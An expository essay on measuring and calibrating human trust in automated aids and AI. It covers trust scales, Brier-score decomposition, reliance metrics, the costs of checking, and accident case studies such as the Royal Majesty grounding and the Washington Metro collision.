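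This user's trust might still be at the right level by luck. For this reason, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The difference would matter if a software update made the model worse, because the user would go on trusting it as before. Scharowski and colleagues use "warranted" more loosely, for any trust in a trustworthy machine, so they would count this user's trust as warranted until the update.

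Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. However, a user's trust may stay the same only because nothing they can see has changed. Trust can also fall and still be too high, for instance if it drops from 6 to 5 out of 7 when the model's accuracy drops from 95% to 55%. The test therefore comes closer to measuring resolution than calibration.

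### Why a trust score can't be compared with an error rate

The Jian scale gives no basis for converting a trust score into a percentage and comparing it with a system's accuracy. Suppose pilots give a warning system an average of 5.2 out of 7, and its warnings are right 85% of the time. Dividing 5.2 by 7 gives 74%, while counting from the bottom of the scale, which is 1, gives 70%. Concluding from either figure that the pilots trust the system too little assumes that the top score means "always right" and that the steps between answers are equal. The scale supports neither assumption. A pilot could reasonably call a system "extremely" dependable while knowing that it sometimes fails.

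*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises the many studies that still measure trust with one general self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and performance. An experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. The system was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of those people saw. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the advice. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without these explanations and 4.40 with them, or about 57% of the way up the scale. This looks like undertrust compared with 86% accuracy, but slight overtrust compared with 50%.

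In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to establish which scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale are too low or too high. The scale has nine items and gives an average score from 1 to 5. The researchers showed 938 people a video about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments. People completed the scale and chose a description of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers treated these two extreme answers as signs of undertrust and overtrust. Based on the scores of people who gave those answers, they classed averages up to 2.30 as undertrust and averages from 3.61 as overtrust.

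This calculation did not use the systems' performance. Under these ranges, a score of 4 counts as overtrust even if the system never failed, and a score of 3 counts as adequate trust even if it never worked. Beltrão and colleagues say that the ranges are only a starting point and need interpretation in context. But without performance data, a score can't show whether trust is calibrated.

### Asking for a percentage

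Researchers can avoid the mismatch of units by asking people how likely the machine is to be right. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* defines trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the machine will succeed. Users overtrust the machine when their estimate is above the true probability and undertrust it when their estimate is below. Like the percentages in Schaefer's scale, these estimates are easy to compare with the machine's record but measure something narrower than an attitude.

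Suppose an aid identifies ships on a screen. Half the cases are easy and half are hard. The aid is right on 95% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, so it is right 80% of the time overall. Before each case, users estimate the chance that the aid will be right. User A always says 80%. User B says 95% for easy cases and 65% for hard ones. Both users are calibrated, because their estimates match how often the aid is right, but only B's estimates have resolution, meaning that they separate the cases where the aid is more reliable from those where it is less reliable.

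The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures the difference:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the user's estimate for case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. User A is off by 0.2 when the aid is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong, so A's expected score is

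$$0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16$$

The same calculation for User B gives 0.0475 on easy cases and 0.2275 on hard ones, for an average of 0.1375. Users get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, so researchers can pay them based on their scores without encouraging them to exaggerate.

To see where a score comes from, researchers can group the cases in which a user gave the same estimate and split the score into three parts:

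$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of cases in group $k$, $f_k$ is the user's estimate for that group, $\bar o_k$ is how often the aid was right in it, and $\bar o$ is how often the aid was right overall. Uncertainty depends only on the aid and is 0.16 for everyone in this example. Two more users show what the other parts measure:

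| User | Estimate, easy cases | Estimate, hard cases | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| B | 95% | 65% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| C | 99% | 85% | 0.0208 | 0.0225 | 0.1583 |
| D | 81% | 79% | 0.0196 | 0.0225 | 0.1571 |

User C overtrusts the aid on both kinds of case but still scores slightly better than A, who is calibrated. Because the formula squares the errors, the score also doesn't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. Researchers should therefore also report the average estimate minus the aid's accuracy, which for C is 92% minus 80%, or 12 percentage points of overtrust.

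User D shows that resolution in the Brier score differs from resolution in Lee and See's sense. D's estimates barely change between easy and hard cases, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. But D still gives different estimates for the two kinds of case, so the Brier formula assigns D the same resolution as B and counts the small size of the difference as calibration error.

The differences between these scores are also hard to detect. A single wrong answer from the aid greatly affects a user's score, so the expected gap between A and B reaches twice its standard error only after about 100 cases, far more than many experiments include.

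### Tracking trust as the machine changes

Experimenters can also keep the ordinary trust scale and check whether ratings rise and fall with the machine's performance. In Lee and Moray's experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant, operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe the model that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings, which can be written as

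$$T_t=\phi_1T_{t-1}+A_1(P_t+\phi_2P_{t-1})+A_2(F_t+\phi_3F_{t-1})+a_t$$

Trust on trial $t$ depends on trust on the previous trial, on the plant's performance $P$ and any fault $F$ on both trials, and on random variation $a_t$. The constants $A_1$ and $A_2$ give the effects of performance and faults, and the $\phi$ terms give the influence of the previous trial. If $\phi_1$ were 0.8 and the other two were zero, trust would move a fifth of the remaining distance to its new level on each trial after a lasting drop in performance, and cover about half the distance in three trials.

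Slow change like this can be reasonable. When a machine has worked hundreds of times, one failure is weak evidence that it is unreliable, and an operator who lost all trust in it would be overreacting. A quick response makes more sense when something visible, such as fog, shows that the machine's capability has changed.

Tracking can't show whether the level of trust is right. Suppose a controller's reliability falls from 90% to 60%, and one operator's trust falls from 9 to 6 while another's falls from 6 to 3. Both ratings fall by 3 points, and they don't show which operator is calibrated. The model's constants are also hard to apply to a new task, because researchers would first have to define performance and faults for it, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out.

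### Judging reliance case by case

Many researchers look at behaviour instead. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. The simplest approach sorts each decision into one of four groups:

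| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Aid is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two reasons for errors in this table. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that a user follows and $F$ the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

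$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the user tells right advice from wrong. Bias, $c$, is their general readiness to follow advice, with negative values for people who tend to follow it.

A user who follows 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a $d'$ of 1.03 and a $c$ of -0.77. One who follows 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has almost the same $d'$, 1.05, but a $c$ of 0. For yes-or-no decisions, which user does better depends on how often the aid is right. If it is right 80% of the time, the first user gets 80% of decisions right and the second gets 70%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the first gets 60% right and the second still gets 70%.

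Because agreement alone doesn't show reliance, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to decide before seeing the advice, and count only cases in which the aid disagrees with a user and one of them is right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong answers changed to the aid's right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong and the aid right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept against the aid's wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the user was right and the aid wrong}}$$

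Among people who saw the hotel reviews without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that people switched to the aid's answer 28.1% of the time when they were right and the aid was wrong, almost as often as they switched when the aid was right (29.6%). It seems more likely that they usually kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

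### Where measures of reliance disagree

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Ten compared only the advice with the final decision, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which focuses on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Raees and Papangelis set out how each approach labels the eight possible outcomes:

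| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Final decision only | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
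| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

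The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about over-reliance. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice in 100 cases. In 60 of them, the user had already chosen the same wrong answer and keeps it. In the other 40, the user had chosen the right answer, and keeps it in 36 but switches to the aid's answer in 4. The user's final answer matches the wrong advice in 64% of cases, which looks like serious over-reliance. But the user's relative self-reliance, the share of initially right answers kept despite wrong advice, is 90%. This user is bad at the task but rarely abandons a right answer because of the aid.

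Asking people for a first answer could change what they do, since they may be reluctant to abandon it. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, some people predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested before seeing an AI's prediction, and others saw the AI's prediction first. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported no clear differences in accuracy when they reanalysed the data for *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

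### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues argue that judging each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right can be misleading. Suppose a user and an aid disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The aid is right on 900 of them, and the user has no way to tell which. The best policy is to follow the aid every time. A user who follows it on 950 questions, chosen at random, will on average follow wrong advice 95 times and reject right advice 45 times. Over-reliance looks like the bigger problem, although the user would do better by following the aid more.

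Guo and colleagues compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the user and the aid are to be right, given all the information available in each case. They define the user's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the aid. They then divide the user's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

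For example, suppose the user and the aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The aid is right on 45 of the 50 easy questions and 20 of the 50 hard ones, and the user is right on the rest.

| Decision-maker | Follows the aid on easy cases | Follows the aid on hard cases | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| The user | 40 | 30 | 61 |
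| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the aid 70 times | 50 | 20 | 71 |

The user follows the aid 70 times and the ideal decision-maker follows it 50 times, so the user over-relies. Over-reliance loses the user only 4 right answers (75 minus 71), while following the aid in the wrong cases loses 10 (71 minus 61). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the user and the aid, which here is 10 (75 minus 65). Reliance loss is therefore 0.4 and discrimination loss is 1.0. Training this user only to follow the aid less often would address the smaller loss.

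Even the ideal decision-maker follows wrong advice on 5 easy cases and rejects right advice on 20 hard ones, which gives a relative AI reliance of 69% and a relative self-reliance of 86%. Schemmer and colleagues accept that 100% on both is only a theoretical goal, but their measures don't show how close a person could have come to it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

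The ideal is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with test questions or hotel reviews. If researchers treat the observed outcomes as known probabilities, the ideal decision-maker becomes almost all-knowing and people's losses look too large. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a less demanding ideal, and reached the same conclusions.

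Measures of reliance can also disagree with people's estimates of an agent's accuracy. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which a drone inspected roads for potholes and was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The researchers expected people to be right more than 75% of the time by hand. Since trust is hard to measure directly, the researchers counted participants as overtrusting if they chose automatic inspection when they would have done better by hand. A participant who thought the drone had a 70% chance of being right in bad weather, but gave themselves an 80% chance, would inspect by hand. Their choice would not reveal that they had overestimated the drone by 20 percentage points.

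Resolution also affects decisions only in some situations. If users A and B from the ship example would get only 60% of hard cases right on their own, both do best to follow the aid every time. If they would get 75% right, B will see that the aid does worse than that on hard cases and will take over. A, who thinks the aid is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, will keep following it and get 80% of all cases right, compared with 85% for B.

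### Which reliability figure should trust match?

All these comparisons except tracking require a figure for how often the machine is right, or would be in similar cases, and there is often more than one such figure. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86% of reviews in general and on 50% of those in the experiment. The 50% figure is the better standard for the decisions people made in the experiment, while 86% would be better for someone about to use the AI on ordinary reviews.

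The accuracy a user observes may also differ from an aid's long-run accuracy. An aid that is right 80% of the time in the long run can easily be right in only 14 of the first 20 cases. A user who then estimates its accuracy at 70% has drawn a sensible conclusion from the evidence, but undertrusts the aid relative to its long-run record.

An average can also hide differences that users could exploit. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often on some kinds of case than on others. Someone who knows which kinds the model handles better can reasonably trust it on those. Jacovi and colleagues add that a test result is good evidence only if the test cases resemble those users will meet. For example, a medical model may do well on samples like its training data but badly on samples with rare features.

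Choosing a figure is even harder for chatbots. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and lets them decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reports accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

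Models can rank differently on accuracy and hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%, but MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

Neither figure alone shows how often a model's answers are right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 5% and the other with a rate of 60%. On the remaining 40 questions, the first gives 2 wrong answers and the second gives 24. The chance that an answer is right, once the model has given one, is

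$$\frac{60}{60+2}\approx97\%\qquad\frac{60}{60+24}\approx71\%$$

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, but a user should expect an answer from one to be right 97% of the time and an answer from the other to be right 71% of the time. A person's report of how much they trust "AI" can't be checked against either figure.

Naming the model helps but isn't enough. Artificial Analysis advises choosing a model based on how it will be used, because performance varies between subjects. Scores also depend on which questions are in the test. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed.

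The most useful figure for a lawyer is how often a particular model is right on legal questions like their own. But the more closely the questions have to match the lawyer's own, the fewer there are to check. If the lawyer has checked 20 such answers and found 18 correct, the model's long-run accuracy on them could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%, so nobody could say that a lawyer who estimates 75% trusts the model too little, or that one who estimates 95% trusts it too much.

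## Why not aim for as much trust as possible?

Machines make errors, which can cause harm if nobody catches them. People can catch errors by checking, but checking takes time and effort. People who trust a machine too much will let harmful errors through, while people who trust it too little will waste time checking answers that are nearly always right, or do the work themselves. It is therefore better to work out how much trust each machine deserves, even though it would be simpler to make people trust machines as much as possible.

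Besides misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation* discusses "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people will do the part left to them. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time. Checking an answer costs 5, in money or any other unit, and always catches an error. If $p$ is the chance of an error, $L$ the loss from an error that nobody catches and $C$ the cost of a check, relying on the aid unchecked is better only when

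$$pL<C$$

| Loss from an error | Expected loss without checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | Check |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | Rely on the aid |

The aid is right 90% of the time in every row. A calibrated user believes this whatever the task, but checks the aid's answers only when an error would be serious. Users' beliefs about an aid should match its reliability, but how they act on its answers should also depend on the stakes.

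People can lose by either overestimating or underestimating an aid's accuracy. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time and a check costs 5. When an error costs 100, someone who thinks the aid is right 98% of the time expects to lose only 2 by not checking, so they rely on it. They actually lose 10 on average, 5 more than a check would have cost. When an error costs 20, someone who thinks the aid is right 70% of the time expects to lose 6 by not checking, so they pay 5 for a check that saves only 2 on average.

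A mistaken belief about an aid's reliability can be harmless on one task and lead to the wrong choice on another. When an error would mean a loss of 100, anyone who thinks the aid is less than 95% reliable will choose to check, so a user who thinks it is 80% reliable still does the right thing. Checking becomes worthwhile when the loss from an error exceeds $C/p$, which is 50 for this aid. A user who thinks the aid is right 95% of the time would put this threshold at 100, and would wrongly skip the check on every task where the loss is between 50 and 100.

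The calculation also leaves out what people learn from checking. If nobody ever checks the aid, nobody will notice when it gets worse. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes more effort than the likely benefit to that one answer justifies.

### The Royal Majesty

Lee and See give the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. It shows how long a fault can last when nobody checks for it properly. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

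About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR", but it was in a room behind the officers' console. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognise the change, so it kept steering by the estimates. The ship drifted about 17 miles off course, and the officers did not notice for about 34 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See mention.

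The officers made some checks, but most of them could not have revealed the fault. They plotted the ship's position every hour using data from the same GPS receiver. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but the two agreed because both now used the same speed and heading. An older radio navigation system called Loran-C showed the ship's true position when it ran aground, but the NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately compared it with the GPS. On the last evening, lookouts reported unexpected red lights and later blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing. He also told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not.

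Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. If comparing the two systems cost $10 of an officer's time, a 1 in 700,000 chance of preventing that loss would have justified it, even ignoring the danger to the passengers. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers were probably right to think it rarely failed. They still should have checked it, because so much depended on it. Their trust also had poor temporal specificity, since it apparently stayed high despite signs that something had changed.

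### An accident in which the automation worked

In July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation worked exactly as designed but the crew misunderstood it. All three pilots in the cockpit said afterwards that they had expected the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to engage by itself and maintain the selected speed.

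These pilots misunderstood when the autothrottle would act, so knowing how rarely it broke down would not have helped them. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity. The NTSB's explanation also included inadequate descriptions of the system in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, poor communication between the pilots, and fatigue. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the airline, the NTSB called for more flying by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights.

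### Following a robot in a fire

Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives more detail. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each participant to a conference room. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. While the participant was inside the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then directed the participant to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

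All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. That result is striking, though that half was only 13 people, so up to about a quarter of similar people could still refuse to follow it. However, the smoke was in the hallway participants had come through, so another exit may have seemed sensible whatever they thought of the robot.

Further tests are harder to explain this way. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. But Georgia Tech reports 42 volunteers in total, which leaves only 16 for all the additional tests.

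The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also offered other explanations. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. If they felt safe, they had little to lose by following a bad guide, so even participants who distrusted the robot could reasonably have followed it.

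In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of danger may make people more willing to shift responsibility to a robot. If that is why participants followed the robot, people should follow it even more readily in a real fire. But if participants followed it because they felt safe, real danger should make people more careful.

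A staged fire can't easily settle the question. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) points out that participants know they are in an experiment, and that if the emergency doesn't convince them, it is unclear what the data mean. Wagner, who worked on the original experiment, likewise warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) against assuming that laboratory results show how people will react to a real emergency.

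People also behave differently when there are others to follow. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. Wagner describes another team's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot. Robinette and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that people can follow a robot despite its bad record, but it doesn't show that they usually will.

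### Alarms that people ignore

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They say designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous situations and only 1% of safe ones, and one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million situations, the 100 dangerous ones produce 99 alarms and the 999,900 safe ones produce 9,999. Only about 1% of the alarms are real, so people will soon learn to ignore them.

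Something similar happened on the Washington Metro in June 2009, when a train ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that equipment on one section of track had missed almost every train for five days. When a train stopped there, the automatic control system treated the track as empty and signalled the next train to go ahead at 55 mph.

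The control centre's software produced roughly 8,000 alarms a week about track equipment that seemed to be reporting trains wrongly. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. In the Washington Post, Tyson (2010) quotes an NTSB investigator who said the alarms "were being ignored" because there were so many.

The controllers would have struggled to do much else. If each alarm took five minutes to investigate, 8,000 a week would take about 667 hours, enough to keep four people working day and night. The software also deleted these alarms if nobody acknowledged them within a minute. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision.

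If the controllers had trusted the alarms more, they would have had an impossible amount of work. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits, which detect trains, produced most of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have removed many false alarms and given the controllers better reason to act on the rest.

Too much trust may also have contributed. According to Greater Greater Washington's *WMATA Board not at fault for crash, but needs to step up*, the NTSB said safety officials ignored the problems because they assumed the system was "failsafe". If so, the officials trusted the train control system too much, while the controllers had good reason to distrust its alarms. A single question about trust in "the system" would not distinguish between these attitudes.

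The driver of the stopped train had also broken the rules by driving manually, because he doubted automatic control would stop the train properly at stations. This could count as disuse, but it did not cause the fault, since the track equipment failed to detect trains under either manual or automatic control.

Drivers on the same railway have also caught a machine's errors. In 2005, a similar fault near Rosslyn station let two trains under automatic control approach the train ahead too fast. Both drivers noticed and braked. They estimated that they stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short.

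### What accident reports can and can't show about trust

Investigators can often reconstruct what a machine did and which warnings it gave, but they have much less evidence of how much people trusted it. The Royal Majesty's officers had not filled out a trust questionnaire before they sailed, and the NTSB wrote only that they "may have believed" they no longer needed a second source of position data. The driver of the moving Metro train died in the collision, so the NTSB inferred from her experience that she had probably come to trust the automatic system. In any case, she applied the emergency brake but could not see the stopped train soon enough to avoid it.

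Survivors' accounts may also be inaccurate. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them only about a mile apart. By then the ship was many miles off course, and Loran-C appears to have been working throughout the voyage. He may have remembered wrongly, made the comparison carelessly or not made it at all.

The NTSB called the officers' mistake "overreliance", which describes what they did but not necessarily their attitude. *On Your Watch*, an article about automation on ships, gives more weight to how the crew and the equipment worked together. It treats the grounding as one example of how a small failure grows into a series of misunderstandings between people and machines. On this account, a clearer display might have helped more than changing how much the officers trusted the GPS.

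Accident reports also can't show how often misuse leads to harm, because they leave out the crews who rely on a machine in the same way and arrive safely. They don't allow a fair comparison between misuse and disuse either, because investigators examine a ship that runs aground but usually not the hours people waste by refusing a useful machine. A long list of accidents is therefore poor evidence that overtrust is more common than undertrust.

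### Could too little trust be the main problem?

Campaigns to get people to adopt new technology often treat low trust as the obstacle. *Overtrusting robots* quotes the European Commission as saying that people should be able to trust digital technology and that trustworthiness is "a prerequisite for its uptake".

A machine can't help people who refuse to use it, and in an emergency people could die as a result. Wagner notes that when the World Trade Center was bombed in 1993, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot that could identify the safest way out could do more good if people trusted it, and Wagner suggests that it may need a commanding manner.

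This is a good reason to raise trust that is too low, but not to raise it without limit. In the earlier example, the aid is right 90% of the time. A user whose estimate of its accuracy rises from 70% to 90% saves 3 on each task where an error costs 20. Another user whose estimate rises from 90% to 98% loses 5 on each task where an error costs 100. A campaign that tells everyone to trust the aid more could have both effects.

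People can also adopt a machine and still check its output. A hospital unsure about a diagnostic system can use it and have doctors confirm its findings until they know how often it is wrong. The Commission's remark is about trustworthiness, which makers can increase by improving their machines as well as by persuading people that the machines already work.

### When people make the machine's answers worse

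The cost example assumed that a check always catches an error and never creates one. Suppose instead that a reviewer corrects 60% of an aid's wrong answers but also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| Aid's reliability | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 98% | 12 | 49 | -37 |

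The reviewer improves the results of the less accurate aid and worsens those of the more accurate one, even before counting the time spent on review. With these figures, checking stops helping once the aid is right more than about 92% of the time. This is a sound objection to having people routinely check a machine that is much better than they are.

High trust in the second aid is calibrated because the aid is right 98% of the time, so people should accept its answers without checking them. If its reliability fell to 90%, they should start checking again, which means somebody still has to keep track of how well it works. This case doesn't support aiming for as much trust as possible.

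A check can also be useful even if it is less accurate than the machine. The Royal Majesty's officers thought the GPS was better than their other instruments, and normally they were probably right. Near the US coast, they expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to be within about 500 metres of each other, so an error of 17 miles would have been obvious if they had compared the two. A reviewer who steps in only when the disagreement is this large can catch serious errors without overriding many correct answers. The check can be automated too, and the NTSB recommended that the autopilot's maker build in a comparison of several position receivers, with an alert for the crew.

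### Purpose and accountability

Some people think that trust should also depend on whose interests a machine serves and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Suppose two shopping assistants each give good advice 90% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other's mistakes all favour its maker's products. A user has reason to trust them differently even though their overall reliability is the same. Part of this difference fits the cost example, because the user could limit checks on the second assistant to the times it recommends its maker's products. But the user has to know the assistant's purpose to do this, and can't learn it from the 90% figure.

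Holding a machine's maker accountable for errors can change whether users should check its output, even when it doesn't change how reliable they should believe it is. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of making an error that costs 100. A user who bears the full loss expects to lose 10 by not checking, so a check that costs 5 is worthwhile. If the maker has to pay 80 of the 100, the user expects to lose only 2, and the check no longer seems worthwhile. The maker now has a reason to improve the machine, but the total expected loss is still 10, so the user checks too little from the point of view of everyone involved.

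Compensation doesn't address every concern about accountability. A prisoner could reasonably object to a machine deciding on parole, however accurate it is, if nobody has to explain the decision or correct a mistake. Matching trust to reliability helps people decide when to expect a machine to be right, but it doesn't settle which decisions a machine should make.

It also doesn't show who should fix a problem. The NTSB blamed the Royal Majesty's grounding partly on the officers' overreliance, the cruise line's failure to train them, and the design of the navigation system. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the training and design failures come closer to abuse than to misuse. Less trusting officers could have compensated for those failures but not corrected them.

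## Does better calibrated trust make human-machine teams perform better?

Suppose an aid that identifies ships is right 80% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 70% of the time. Each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent, so the user is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong. Out of 100 cases, on average:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
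| **Aid right** | 56 | 24 |
| **Aid wrong** | 14 | 6 |

A user who always follows the aid gets 80 cases right. A user who chose the right answer whenever either the user or the aid had it would get 94. Calibrated trust is meant to help users get some of those 14 additional cases right.

Knowing that the aid is right 80% of the time isn't enough to do that. The user and the aid disagree on 38 cases, and the aid is right on 24 of those. If the user follows it on a share $q$ of the disagreements, picked at random, the number of right answers is

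$$56+24q+14(1-q)=70+10q$$

Learning the aid's accuracy would help someone who had been ignoring it, but a user can get more than 80 cases right only by recognizing cases the aid gets wrong. For example, a user who follows the aid on 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong gets about 85 cases right.

The team's accuracy also depends on whether the user and the aid make the same mistakes. If the user always chooses the right answer when either has it, the team gets 100% of cases right when the two never fail on the same case, but only 80% when the user is wrong on every case the aid gets wrong.

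### How much good judgement can add

Perfect choice is an unrealistic target, because it requires knowing the answer already. A model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, gives a better idea of what a sensible user could achieve. In this model, the user and the aid each have evidence that is strong on some cases and weak on others, and the user adds the two together. If their evidence doesn't overlap, the user's accuracy is

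$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_H^2+\beta r_A^2}{\sqrt{r_H^2+\beta^2 r_A^2}}\right)$$

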